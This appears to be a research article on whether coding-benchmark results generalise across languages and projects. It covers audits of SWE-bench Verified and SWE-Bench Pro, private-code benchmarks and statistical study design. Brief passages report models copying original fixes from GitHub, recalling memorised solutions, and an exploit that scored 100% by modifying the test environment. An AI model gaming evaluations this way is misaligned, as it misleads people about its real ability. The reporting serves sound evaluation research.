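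Xiang and colleagues then built RustForger, a scaffold specifically for Rust, after noticing that agents often failed because they couldn't reproduce the reported problem. With the best combination of agent and model, 44.5% of the tasks failed at this stage. RustForger sets up a separate workspace for reproducing the issue, and uses Rust's ability to rewrite its own code to record what chosen functions do as they run. It resolved 28.6% of the issues, which was 37 more issues than OpenHands resolved. Reproducing a bug first should work in any language, but the recording tool would have to be rebuilt for each one.

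### One agent moved from Python to Java

*Kozuchi Agent* is a better test of whether a complete system transfers, because Fujitsu's team ran the same system on Java without changing it. The system makes eight separate attempts at each issue, each producing a patch and some tests. It then runs all the tests on every patch and uses the results to choose a patch.

In Python, a single attempt resolved between 334 and 343 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Choosing among the attempts using each one's own tests resolved 346. Using tests from all the attempts resolved 376, which is 30 more issues, or 6 percentage points. Perfect selection would have resolved 408. These are the team's own counts, but the official evaluation gave the final system 374.

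The system resolved 41 of 128 Java issues and ranked fourth of 42 systems. In Python, it ranked twelfth of 135. It was in the top tenth in both languages, so its relative standing was similar, though the competitors were different.

This doesn't show that the method for choosing patches helps in Java, because the team compared it with other methods only in Python. The team also reports that the agent divided its work between phases such as finding and fixing the code in almost the same proportions in both languages. This suggests that it worked in a similar way, but not that each phase helped equally. The Java failures included problems specific to the Java test environment, which could especially affect a system that chooses patches by running tests. Running the Java issues with a single attempt, and with each attempt's own tests, would show whether the method helps in Java.

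### Reworded prompts

A change to the prompt that shouldn't matter, such as a typing error, sometimes makes a model fail a task it would otherwise solve. The 2022 benchmark ReCode tested this only in Python. In *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025) repeated the experiment in Java, C++ and JavaScript, using 28 kinds of change and four models of 1 to 6 billion parameters.

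In one JavaScript example, a model wrote a correct function called `greatestCommonDivisor`. When the prompt misspelled the name as `grewtestCommonDivisor`, the model wrote an incorrect one. Other changes to prompts replaced words in the description with synonyms. Where the prompt included half of the solution, some changes turned one kind of loop into another or added blank lines.

The team made five versions of each prompt for each kind of change. Under its strict measure, a model had to pass with all five. The table shows the relative drop from the original score, averaged over the four models:

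| What changed | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 68% | 48% | 61% |
| Function name | 65% | 47% | 50% |
| Wording of the given code | 39% | 61% | 44% |
| Layout of the given code | 29% | 47% | 34% |

Scores fell in all 48 combinations of model, language and type of change. The strict measure makes this almost inevitable, because a single failure in five attempts lowers the score, and a model whose answers vary from run to run may fail once even if the rewording has no effect. Under a looser measure that required only three passes out of five, scores still fell in 44 of the 48. So the changes nearly always lowered scores in the other three languages too.

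The size of the effect is much less certain. Rabbi and colleagues conclude that Java is the most robust of the three languages and C++ the most fragile. This holds for changes to the given code, but changes to the description or the function name caused the largest drops in Java and the smallest in C++. The starting scores were also very low when the prompt had no code to continue, with the models solving between 2% and 16% of the 164 problems. The smallest model solved only four problems in Java, so its 90% drop from changed descriptions was measured on just those four.

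The team didn't test its models in Python, so the performance drops it measured can't be compared directly with ReCode's. All four models are also old and weak, and current models would probably have smaller drops.

Model size had a more consistent effect across languages than across model families. Changes to the description hurt the larger InCoder model less than the smaller one in all three languages. The larger CodeGen model lost more than the smaller one in all three, though by only one point in C++.

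## Do multi-file, multi-language benchmarks have the same problem?

Benchmarks with larger tasks and more languages cover work that a study of single-file C programs from RosettaCode leaves out, such as finding the right file in a large project. But their tasks also come from a narrow source, and a change that passes a project's tests may still be wrong or badly written. In 2026, auditors found serious flaws in two of the most widely used of these benchmarks.

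Almost all the tasks come from public GitHub projects whose developers write tests. SWE-rebench V2 covers 20 languages, but Badertdinov and colleagues considered projects in the major languages only if they had at least 25 stars (users' bookmarks) and 15 closed issues. About 580,000 changes passed the early filters, and about one in 18 of those passed the later checks on installation, test stability and clarity. Kjellberg's team filtered RosettaCode similarly by requiring a C solution that compiled. Automatic grading needs such filters, but they tend to exclude software that is hard to install and requests that are hard to interpret, both of which are a normal part of programming work.

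### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped using it on 23 February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks.

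In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, rejecting correct solutions over some unstated detail. One task was to make the code checker Pylint include type information in its diagrams, but the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which isn't mentioned in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for behaviour that the issue didn't describe. One change to the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three bugs. The task described only one, but the tests covered all three.

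The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which were the hardest for o3. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%, slightly above the best score at the time.

Some models did have prior knowledge of the tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned of this parameter from Django's release notes. Narrow tests therefore worsen the effect of contamination, because they favour models that have memorised the original solution over models that find their own.

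OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall. GPT-5 could see the answers and could have revealed parts of them, so a second model checked for this.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), human experts revealed each issue's description piece by piece to models that couldn't see the project, and checked the answers for details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks and could recall the fix or the tests on more than 18%. The 18% figure is the better guide to how many answers a model could have produced from memory, because a model can know about a bug in a famous project without knowing the fix.

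### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, mainly because models seemed to remember less of it. Under the same questioning, models showed fewer and milder cases of recall, and none reproduced a complete fix.

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, built SWE-Bench Pro (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, mostly in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Its reference fixes change an average of 107 lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified require changing only one or two lines.

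To limit contamination, the team took the 731 public tasks from projects with copyleft licences, expecting AI companies to avoid training on such code. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. Scale keeps another 858 tasks secret, and a further 276 come from the private code of 18 startups.

To make the tests fairer, people added a list of requirements to each issue, along with the names of any new functions that the tests call. When Deng and colleagues removed this text, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They explain that without it, the tests reject valid solutions. But the model must then also decide which functions to write and where, which is part of a programmer's job, so some of the drop probably comes from the tasks being harder.

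The table shows the scores of four models on the public and private tasks, in per cent:

| Model | Public, up to 50 turns and $2 per task | Public, up to 250 turns, no cost limit | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9 | 41.8 | 15.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7 | – | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6 | 42.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.5 | – | 10.1 |

Scale Labs' public *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard compares the private scores with the shorter public runs and concludes that unseen code gives a more realistic measure. Contamination would explain the lower private scores, but so would harder projects. Giving the models more time made a bigger difference than changing the code. With the extra time, Sonnet 4 gained 25 points and went from 8 points behind GPT-5 to about level with it.

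### What the audits of SWE-Bench Pro found

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Criticism had begun the day after OpenAI's recommendation, when *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a Claude-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. Its main criticism was that many tests barely checked the required feature. In one task, from a project called Flipt, the original code for "is not one of" mistakenly did the opposite, and the tests required that behaviour.

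In May, another company, Datacurve, reported that SWE-Bench Pro had incorrectly graded about a third of the runs Datacurve reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve was launching its own benchmark, DeepSWE, so it had a reason to look for faults.

OpenAI then audited the benchmark. In July, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 flawed tasks among the 731, while human engineers found 249. In one task, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation after five months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that OpenAI didn't name a replacement this time.

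The firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its ranking of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. The change raised GPT-5.5, running in Codex, from 65 to 76 points and put it ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 73.

Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI, published a repaired version in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. After each change to the instructions, an engineer who hadn't seen the original task had to solve it from the new text alone. The table counts each task once, under its main defect:

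| Defect | Usual effect | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading script or test environment | Correct solutions fail | 247 |
| Tests depend on something the instructions omit | Correct solutions fail | 141 |
| Weak tests | Incomplete solutions pass | 34 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | Task becomes too easy | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | Correct solutions fail | 15 |
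| Other | – | 21 |

The total of 480 tasks (66%) overstates how often the old grades were wrong. Many of the repairs only stopped a script from running a whole project's tests, and this would have changed the grade only in some runs. OpenAI's 30% is probably closer to the share of seriously flawed tasks.

Other flaws raised scores. With internet access, one leading model copied the original fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The old scores therefore contained large errors in both directions, and nobody can tell from a score like 80.3% which were larger.

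On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems resolved 87.2%. The repairs partly explain these high scores. Among 27 tasks with repaired instructions, there were 18 that no system had solved before, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. But the fixes were public before the models came out, so memorisation may also have raised the scores. Scale is repairing its own product, though its main finding, that two thirds of the tasks needed changes, is unflattering to it.

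### Passing the tests and getting merged

Even if a benchmark's tests are correct, a project's maintainers might reject a patch that passes them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

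The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which their projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of the issues would score 50%. Acceptance was still 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average after this adjustment, compared with 35 points without it.

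Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would usually get comments and revise the work, so METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

The adjustment is uncertain because it uses a rate based on 47 patches, which has a standard error of about 7 points that METR's intervals leave out. The maintainers also couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The study covers three Python projects and models from 2024 and 2025, so the gap may well differ for other projects, languages and models.

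METR's results also seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit. The maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. But OpenAI audited tasks that its model kept failing, which is where unfair tests would be concentrated. A patch that fails an unfair test can also have a real fault.

Tests are even less informative when a change is meant to preserve behaviour. *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on moving 20 whole projects to different technology. An agent can pass the behavioural tests by copying the old implementation, so the benchmark first checks that the migration happened.

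Snorkel AI, another data company, tries to grade quality as well as correctness in its *Senior SWE-Bench*, released in 2026. The benchmark's web page compares two versions of a request to add Google Books as a data source for the Open Library website. SWE-Bench Pro's version has 6,008 characters and mentions about 39 pieces of code by name, while Snorkel's has 639 characters and mentions none.

Fixed tests would reject many good answers to such a loose request, as the fall in SWE-Bench Pro scores without the added text suggests. Snorkel therefore has an AI agent write tests to fit each submission, following recipes written by human experts. To count as a "tasteful solve", a submission must pass the benchmark's own checks and the agent's tests, and meet four quality thresholds, one of which limits unnecessary code. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with tasteful solves on 24.0% of tasks, followed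 by Claude Sonnet 5 with 19.4% and GPT-5.5 with 16.0%.

A working patch that misses one quality threshold counts as a failure, so the 24.0% isn't the share of patches that work. Snorkel chose the thresholds, and stricter or looser ones would change the score. An AI-written test can also be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written graders with the official ones on 138 checked tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The best method's agreement was 0.72, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions. Those graders were written without access to the submissions, though, so Snorkel's may do better.

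### Ten tasks from private companies

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests agents on private code licensed from businesses, including an event-planning app and a financial service. One task is to fix a billing system that has stopped charging tax. Each business on the platform handles tax differently, and some customers are exempt. The agent has to use the code and the connected services to work out where everything belongs.

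Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted ten such tasks eight times, for 640 runs in total. The best was Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, with 38.8%, or 31 of its 80 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 27. The table compares the six models that also appear in the results for SWE-Bench Pro V2:

| Model | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 18.8% |
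| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 33.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 28.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 31.2% |

Every model scored at least 60 points lower on Real-SWE than on SWE-Bench Pro V2, which is far too large a drop to be chance. The changes in ranking are weaker evidence, because the scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 are within about 4 points of each other and Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Three of the models also used different scaffolds on the two benchmarks.

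Repeating a task eight times measures how reliably a model solves it, but adds little information about other tasks. In Dan and colleagues' data, differences between tasks account for 32% of the variation in success. If two runs on the same Real-SWE task have a correlation of 0.32, then by the formula for issues from one project, 80 runs provide about as much information as 25 independent runs. The best score of 38.8% would then be uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way.

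Private code protects the benchmark from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the tests. Specific Labs writes that its instructions state every requirement or make it reasonably discoverable. Scale's team intended the same for SWE-Bench Pro, but outside audits of its public tasks showed how often this had failed. A company that licenses private code also has a commercial interest in showing that such code is hard for models.

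The results also cannot show what causes the 60-point gap. The code is private, the instructions are shorter, the tasks involve outside services, and some of the tests may be unfair. Any of these could lower a score.

### Grading errors that look like model failures

Short programs don't test whether a model can find its way around a project, follow its conventions or avoid breaking other features, which is an argument for broad benchmarks. But each added language and project brings its own build tools and test programs, and a fault in any of them can look like a failure by the model.

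These faults often affect one language more than another. In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the grading script for Go ran the whole project's tests and sometimes ran out of memory or time. The script that read JavaScript results assigned some tests to the wrong file and lost some failures. Python's test tool could start up to 128 parallel processes and crash. Scale had reported that models generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript, but the grading faults also differed between languages.

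Badertdinov and colleagues faced similar problems. In C and C++, the tests ran the old version of a program unless the script recompiled it after applying the patch. In Scala, the order and names of tests could change between runs, so the team used structured reports instead of printed output.

Benchmark builders tend to mistake grader defects for model errors. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which has agents rebuild old software, reports 28 defects in the team's own graders. Of these, 24 rejected correct work, and in all but one case the team had initially thought the model was wrong. Graders can also accept wrong work. A fluid-simulation task gave full marks to a 134-line program that evaluated formulas printed in the specification instead of simulating anything. Zhang and colleagues describe an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench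 Pro without solving any task, because the tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

### What a small controlled benchmark does better

A contest problem that reads a few numbers and prints one leaves little room for such faults. A parallel benchmark such as Multi-LCB also uses the same tasks in every language, so a gap between Python and Rust can't come from different tasks. Researchers can change one thing at a time, as GeneBench does with code complexity, which is harder to do with Real-SWE's billing system.

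Benchmarks of short exercises can be contaminated. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 paper in which models did much better on the HumanEval and MBPP problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones. But a leaked ten-line exercise is far easier to replace than a task in a large project. Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's tasks from scratch, with a hand-written grader for each, and Epoch AI counts only 113 of them.

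Small tasks are also easier to repeat, which matters most for measuring the effect of a method. Kjellberg didn't compare five attempts with compiler messages against five without, but doing so would only require more short programs from the same models. Broad benchmarks can support a controlled comparison too, but it takes more compute. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, which took 5,778 runs. The choice of scaffold accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in success and the model for 2.7%. About 65% was unexplained, and one run per task in each combination isn't enough to break it down further. Repeating the runs would take many more tokens, since Kimi K3 used between 1.3 and 2.6 million for every task it solved, depending on the scaffold. On the much smaller HumanEval problems, Chen and colleagues were able to generate 200 answers each.

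## How can a study be designed so that its result generalises?

Short exercises are easy to control, and tasks from real projects are closer to what programmers do. A study can have some of both advantages by setting the same short exercises in several languages and adding one collection of tasks from real projects. To decide how many tasks and languages to include, researchers have to know where the differences between scores come from.

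### A score as a sum of effects

Suppose several models attempt the same tasks in several languages. Let *Y<sub>mtl</sub>* be the result for model *m* on task *t* in language *l*, with 1 for a program that passes the tests and 0 for one that fails. A standard statistical model splits it into eight parts:

$$Y_{mtl} = \mu + M_m + T_t + L_l + (MT)_{mt} + (ML)_{ml} + (TL)_{tl} + e_{mtl}$$

| Term | Meaning | Example |
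|---|---|---|
| *μ* | Average over all models, tasks and languages | |
| *M* | How good the model is in general | A strong model does well almost everywhere |
| *T* | How easy the task is in general | Adding one to every number in a list |
| *L* | How easy the language is for models in general | Scala had the lowest average in Multi-LCB |
| (*MT*) | The model does unusually well or badly on this task | It saw the solution in training |
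| (*ML*) | The model does unusually well or badly in this language | GPT-OSS 120B in Rust |
| (*TL*) | The task is unusually easy or hard in this language | Picking the whole numbers out of a mixed list, in Python |
| *e* | Everything else, including chance | Another run gives a different answer |

This is the approach of generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972. According to the tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), the theory is about how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others that the researcher would accept equally well.

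In a study that uses only C, the language never changes, so each language term merges with another term:

$$Y_{mt} = \big[\mu + L_C\big] + \big[M_m + (ML)_{mC}\big] + \big[T_t + (TL)_{tC}\big] + \big[(MT)_{mt} + e_{mtC}\big]$$

Researchers can estimate each bracket from the data, but not the separate terms inside it. When they compare models, they measure *M* + (*ML*), the sum of a model's general skill and its particular skill in C. Anyone who treats the ranking as general assumes that the (*ML*) terms are small. The same applies to the effect of a method if one "model" is the plain version and the other has the method added.

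Two models from Multi-LCB show how wrong this assumption can be:

| | Python | Rust | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 74.0 | 47.7 | 60.85 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 71.1 | 70.5 | 70.80 |
| Qwen3's lead | +2.9 | −22.8 | −9.95 |

Qwen3 is 9.95 points worse on average across Python and Rust. It leads by 2.9 points in Python, which is 12.85 points better than its average, and trails by 22.8 points in Rust, which is 12.85 points worse. A Python-only study would measure only the 2.9-point lead and could not separate the average gap from the effect of the language.

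Adding up percentage points is a simplification, because it can predict scores above 100%. For pass-or-fail results, statisticians usually add the effects on a different scale, the log-odds. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes the simplest version, the Rasch model from educational testing:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \theta_m + \beta_i$$

Here *p* is the probability that model *m* solves task *i*, *θ* is the model's overall performance and *β* is the easiness of the task. Under this formula a better model has a higher chance of success on every task. If we replaced tasks with languages, the best model in Python would also be the best in Rust. Rankings can reverse between languages only if the formula includes an interaction between model and language.

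Repeating the runs doesn't help with this problem. The tutorial, which is about using language models to rate text, says that repeated runs with one prompt and one model generalise only to that prompt and model. Repeated runs are still needed to separate chance from a genuine interaction of all the factors, which a single run per combination can't do. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which applies the theory to benchmarks that a language model grades, makes this point and uses three runs.

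### More tasks or more languages?

In the study of C programs from RosettaCode, Llama 3.3 70B wrote programs that compiled for 92.0% of the 699 tasks when it had one attempt. The standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{699}} \approx 0.0103$$

so the 95% interval extends about 2 points either way. With four times as many C tasks, the margin would shrink to about 1 point, but the study would still have no information about Rust. Even the 2 points need some care. The 699 tasks are all the ones that passed the team's filter, not a sample of them, so the margin only makes sense if we imagine a larger supply of similar tasks.

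Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, give a formula for how reliably a benchmark ranks models. They wrote it for scaffolds, and with languages in place of scaffolds it becomes

$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MT}^2/n_T + \sigma_{ML}^2/n_L + \sigma_e^2/(n_T\,n_L)}$$

Each σ² is the variance of the matching term, and the study uses *n<sub>T</sub>* tasks in each of *n<sub>L</sub>* languages. *R* is 0 if the differences between models are all noise and 1 if they would be the same with any other tasks and languages. *R* omits *T*, *L* and (*TL*) because they affect every model equally.

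Suppose σ<sub>M</sub> is 10 points, σ<sub>ML</sub> is 6, and the other two are 30 each (invented figures):

| Design | Answers per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 700 tasks in one language | 700 | 0.72 |
| Unlimited tasks in one language | Unlimited | 0.74 |
| The same 175 tasks in each of four languages | 700 | 0.87 |

The four-language study costs about the same to run as the first design and ranks models more reliably than a one-language study of any size, but its score in each language is less precise. For a compile rate of 92%, the margin of error with 175 tasks is about 4 points instead of 2.

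Hardy and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on agents. Using a statistical model, they projected that unlimited extra tasks would raise the reliability of a benchmark's model ranking by at most about 0.10, while spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would raise it from about 0.44 to 0.75. About 14 tasks from each benchmark would reach 0.71 for roughly $8,000, whereas running all nine in full cost more than $47,000. The nine benchmarks include web browsing and customer service as well as coding. Programming language wasn't one of the factors, so the study doesn't show whether adding languages would help as much.

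### Predicting a thirteenth language

Once a study covers several languages, researchers can estimate how a model would do in one they haven't tested. Ivanova and colleagues report each model's average and standard deviation across their 12 languages. For GPT-OSS 120B these are 67.8 and 5.9. If the languages were a random draw and the scores followed a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for a thirteenth language would be

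$$67.8 \pm 2.201 \times 5.9 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{12}} \approx 67.8 \pm 13.5$$

or about 54 to 81. The 2.201 comes from the *t* distribution, which allows for having only 12 languages to estimate the spread. The 1/12 allows for uncertainty in the average. Testing more languages would make both corrections smaller, but if the standard deviation stayed at 5.9 the margin would never fall below about 11.6 points, because a model's scores really do differ between languages.

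| Model | Average of 12 languages | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B (medium effort) | 67.8 | 5.9 | 54 to 81 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 64.0 | 9.4 | 42 to 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 63.1 | 3.8 | 54 to 72 |

DeepSeek-R1's average is almost 5 points below GPT-OSS's, but the lower ends of their intervals are about equal because DeepSeek-R1's scores vary less. Someone who needs a model for an unknown language and mainly wants to avoid a bad result has little reason to prefer GPT-OSS.

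Neither assumption behind these intervals holds. Ivanova and colleagues chose their languages for popularity, stable tools, and variety in features such as type systems, rather than at random. Models probably do better in popular languages, so the interval is likely to be too optimistic for COBOL.

The scores aren't normally distributed either. Ten of GPT-OSS's 12 scores are between about 66 and 72, and the other two are 57.3 in C# and 54.1 in Scala. An upper limit of 81 is unrealistic because the model's best score is 72.3. A cruder method doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the languages were a random draw, a thirteenth score would be equally likely to rank anywhere from first to thirteenth, so it would have an 11 in 13 chance (85%) of falling between the lowest and highest scores so far, 54.1 and 72.3.

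For GPT-OSS, at least, there is no good substitute for testing the language itself, even when results from a similar language are available. C# resembles Java in many ways, but the model scored 70.4 in Java, 13 points more than in C#.

### Tasks that come from the same project

Another source of error in repository-level benchmarks is that issues from the same project tend to succeed or fail together. The usual error formula doesn't account for this effect, which is extreme in the Go part of Multi-SWE-bench.

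Suppose a model resolves 90% of the issues in three projects and 30% in seven others, with 30 issues in each (invented figures). Its overall score is 48%. The usual formula, applied to all 300 issues, gives a margin of error of about 6 points either way. But if the aim is to learn about projects in general, the study has only ten observations, one per project, and they differ widely. The margin of error calculated from the ten project scores is about 18 points.

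When projects have different numbers of issues, researchers can resample whole projects:

1. Draw ten projects at random from the ten, allowing repeats.
2. Pool all the issues from the drawn projects and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea to questions, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases. It cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for these calculations, cites a case from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) where the corrected standard errors were more than three times the uncorrected ones. That case involved groups of related questions, such as several about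 the same passage of text, so the correction for projects could be smaller or larger.

Resampling works badly with only a few projects, and it can't fix a benchmark where one project dominates. Benchmark builders can prevent this by limiting how many issues each project contributes.

### A better test of compiler feedback

The study of compiler feedback in C is a good example to redesign, because most of the necessary materials already exist.

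The languages should differ in ways that might change the effect. Two obvious candidates are how much the language checks before a program runs and how much public code models have seen in it. Four languages can cover every combination:

| | Common in public code | Rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Types checked before the program runs | C | OCaml |
| Types checked while it runs | Python | Lua |

If feedback helps much more in C and OCaml than in Python and Lua, compile-time checking probably matters. If it helps more in OCaml and Lua, the cause is more likely to be the model's unfamiliarity with those languages. A study of only Python and OCaml couldn't separate these explanations, because OCaml is both less common and checked at compile time. Common languages also tend to have better tools. Adding Rust would help separate the effect of tools from that of familiarity, because Rust has much less public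 code than Python but its compiler gives detailed messages. In Python and Lua, a static analysis tool would have to replace the compiler.

Four or five languages are enough to show whether an effect varies, but not to predict it in a new language. With four languages and the same standard deviation of 5.9, the prediction interval for a fifth would extend about 21 points above and below the mean.

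The tasks should be the same in every language. Recent contest problems in Multi-LCB's plain-text format would work. Each model would attempt each task with three methods:

- up to five fresh attempts;
- up to five attempts in which it revises its last program without seeing the error messages;
- up to five attempts in which it revises its last program with the error messages.

The new study would stop each of the three methods at the first program that compiles or passes the static check, then run hidden tests on that program. This gives the baselines as many attempts as the feedback loop, unlike in the original study. The new study should also report the number of tokens, because a model has to read a program to revise it, so the same number of attempts can take more tokens.

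Because every method faces the same tasks, researchers should compare them task by task. Suppose that fresh attempts solve 120 of 200 tasks and feedback solves 136, a gain of 8 points (invented figures). If we treat the two results as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −1 to 17 points, which includes no effect at all. Now suppose that feedback solved 30 tasks that fresh attempts failed, and fresh attempts solved 14 that feedback failed. The other 156 tasks had the same result either way and add no uncertainty about which method is better. The standard error of the gain is then

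$$\frac{1}{200}\sqrt{30 + 14 - \frac{(30-14)^2}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

and the interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. The same answers now support the conclusion that feedback helps.

A study should report the gain in each language separately, with an uncertainty interval, because an average can hide a language where the method makes performance worse. Showing that the gain differs between two languages takes more data than showing that it exists in one. If the two estimates are independent and equally precise, the standard error of their difference is about 1.4 times that of either estimate, so the study would need twice as many tasks in each language for the same precision.

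Finally, the study should include one set of repository-level tasks. Researchers don't need to build one, since SWE-rebench V2 already covers 20 languages and several thousand projects. These tasks would show whether a gain on short programs carries over to real projects, but they would be a poor way to compare languages.

The short tasks would take fairly little compute. With 200 tasks, five languages, three methods and up to five attempts, each model would write at most 15,000 programs, less than half the number that Chen and colleagues drew from a model on HumanEval. Building a new repository-level benchmark would take more work than most teams could manage if they only want to test a method. Multi-SWE-bench, for example, took about a year and 68 expert annotators.

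A team that can't do all of this can still run a small check. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, read 1,150 records of models' reasoning on the 230 Python tasks in the CoderEval benchmark. They left out the benchmark's Java half, partly because some categories contained very few tasks, but first ran a small pilot that showed no substantial differences in reasoning between the two languages. A small pilot can miss a moderate difference, and the paper gives no numbers for this one, so it is weak evidence that the findings hold in Java, though better than no check at all.

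Testing a second programming language and a second dataset can also prevent a mistaken conclusion. *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts* (Afrin, Midolo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models write worse code when the prompt isn't in English. On CoderEval's Python tasks, Chinese prompts consistently gave more correct code than English ones. In Java, no prompt language was best throughout. On ClassEval, where models write whole Python classes, the advantage of Chinese held only in part. A study of Python functions alone would have missed these limits.

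### When one dataset and one language are enough

One genuine counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something always happens. In Multi-LCB, OpenReasoning-Nemotron 32B solved 64.4% of the problems in Python and 2.8% in Rust. This refutes the idea that any model that does well on contest problems in Python will do well on them in other popular languages. A testing error can produce a false counterexample, as in Endoh's comparison, where the Rust programs seemed to fail until Luu found the fault in the test.

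One case can also show that something is possible. GPT-OSS 120B scored nearly the same in Python and Rust, so a model need not be worse in Rust. Contamination is the main threat to this kind of argument.

A narrow study is often the best way to isolate a mechanism. GeneBench makes Python programs more complex while keeping their behaviour the same, and a second language would have made the comparison harder to control. Some arguments about mechanisms don't depend on the data at all. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, propose a way to detect errors without tests. A model writes two programs for the same task, and if they give different outputs for the same input, at least one must be wrong. Two programs can disagree only if the first or the second is wrong, so

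$$P(\text{they disagree}) \le 2 \times P(\text{a program is wrong})$$

This holds in any language, provided each input has exactly one correct output. On HumanEval and MBPP, the method detected about two thirds of the tasks where a model made errors, but Valentin and colleagues warn that this rate may not hold for harder tasks or other languages.

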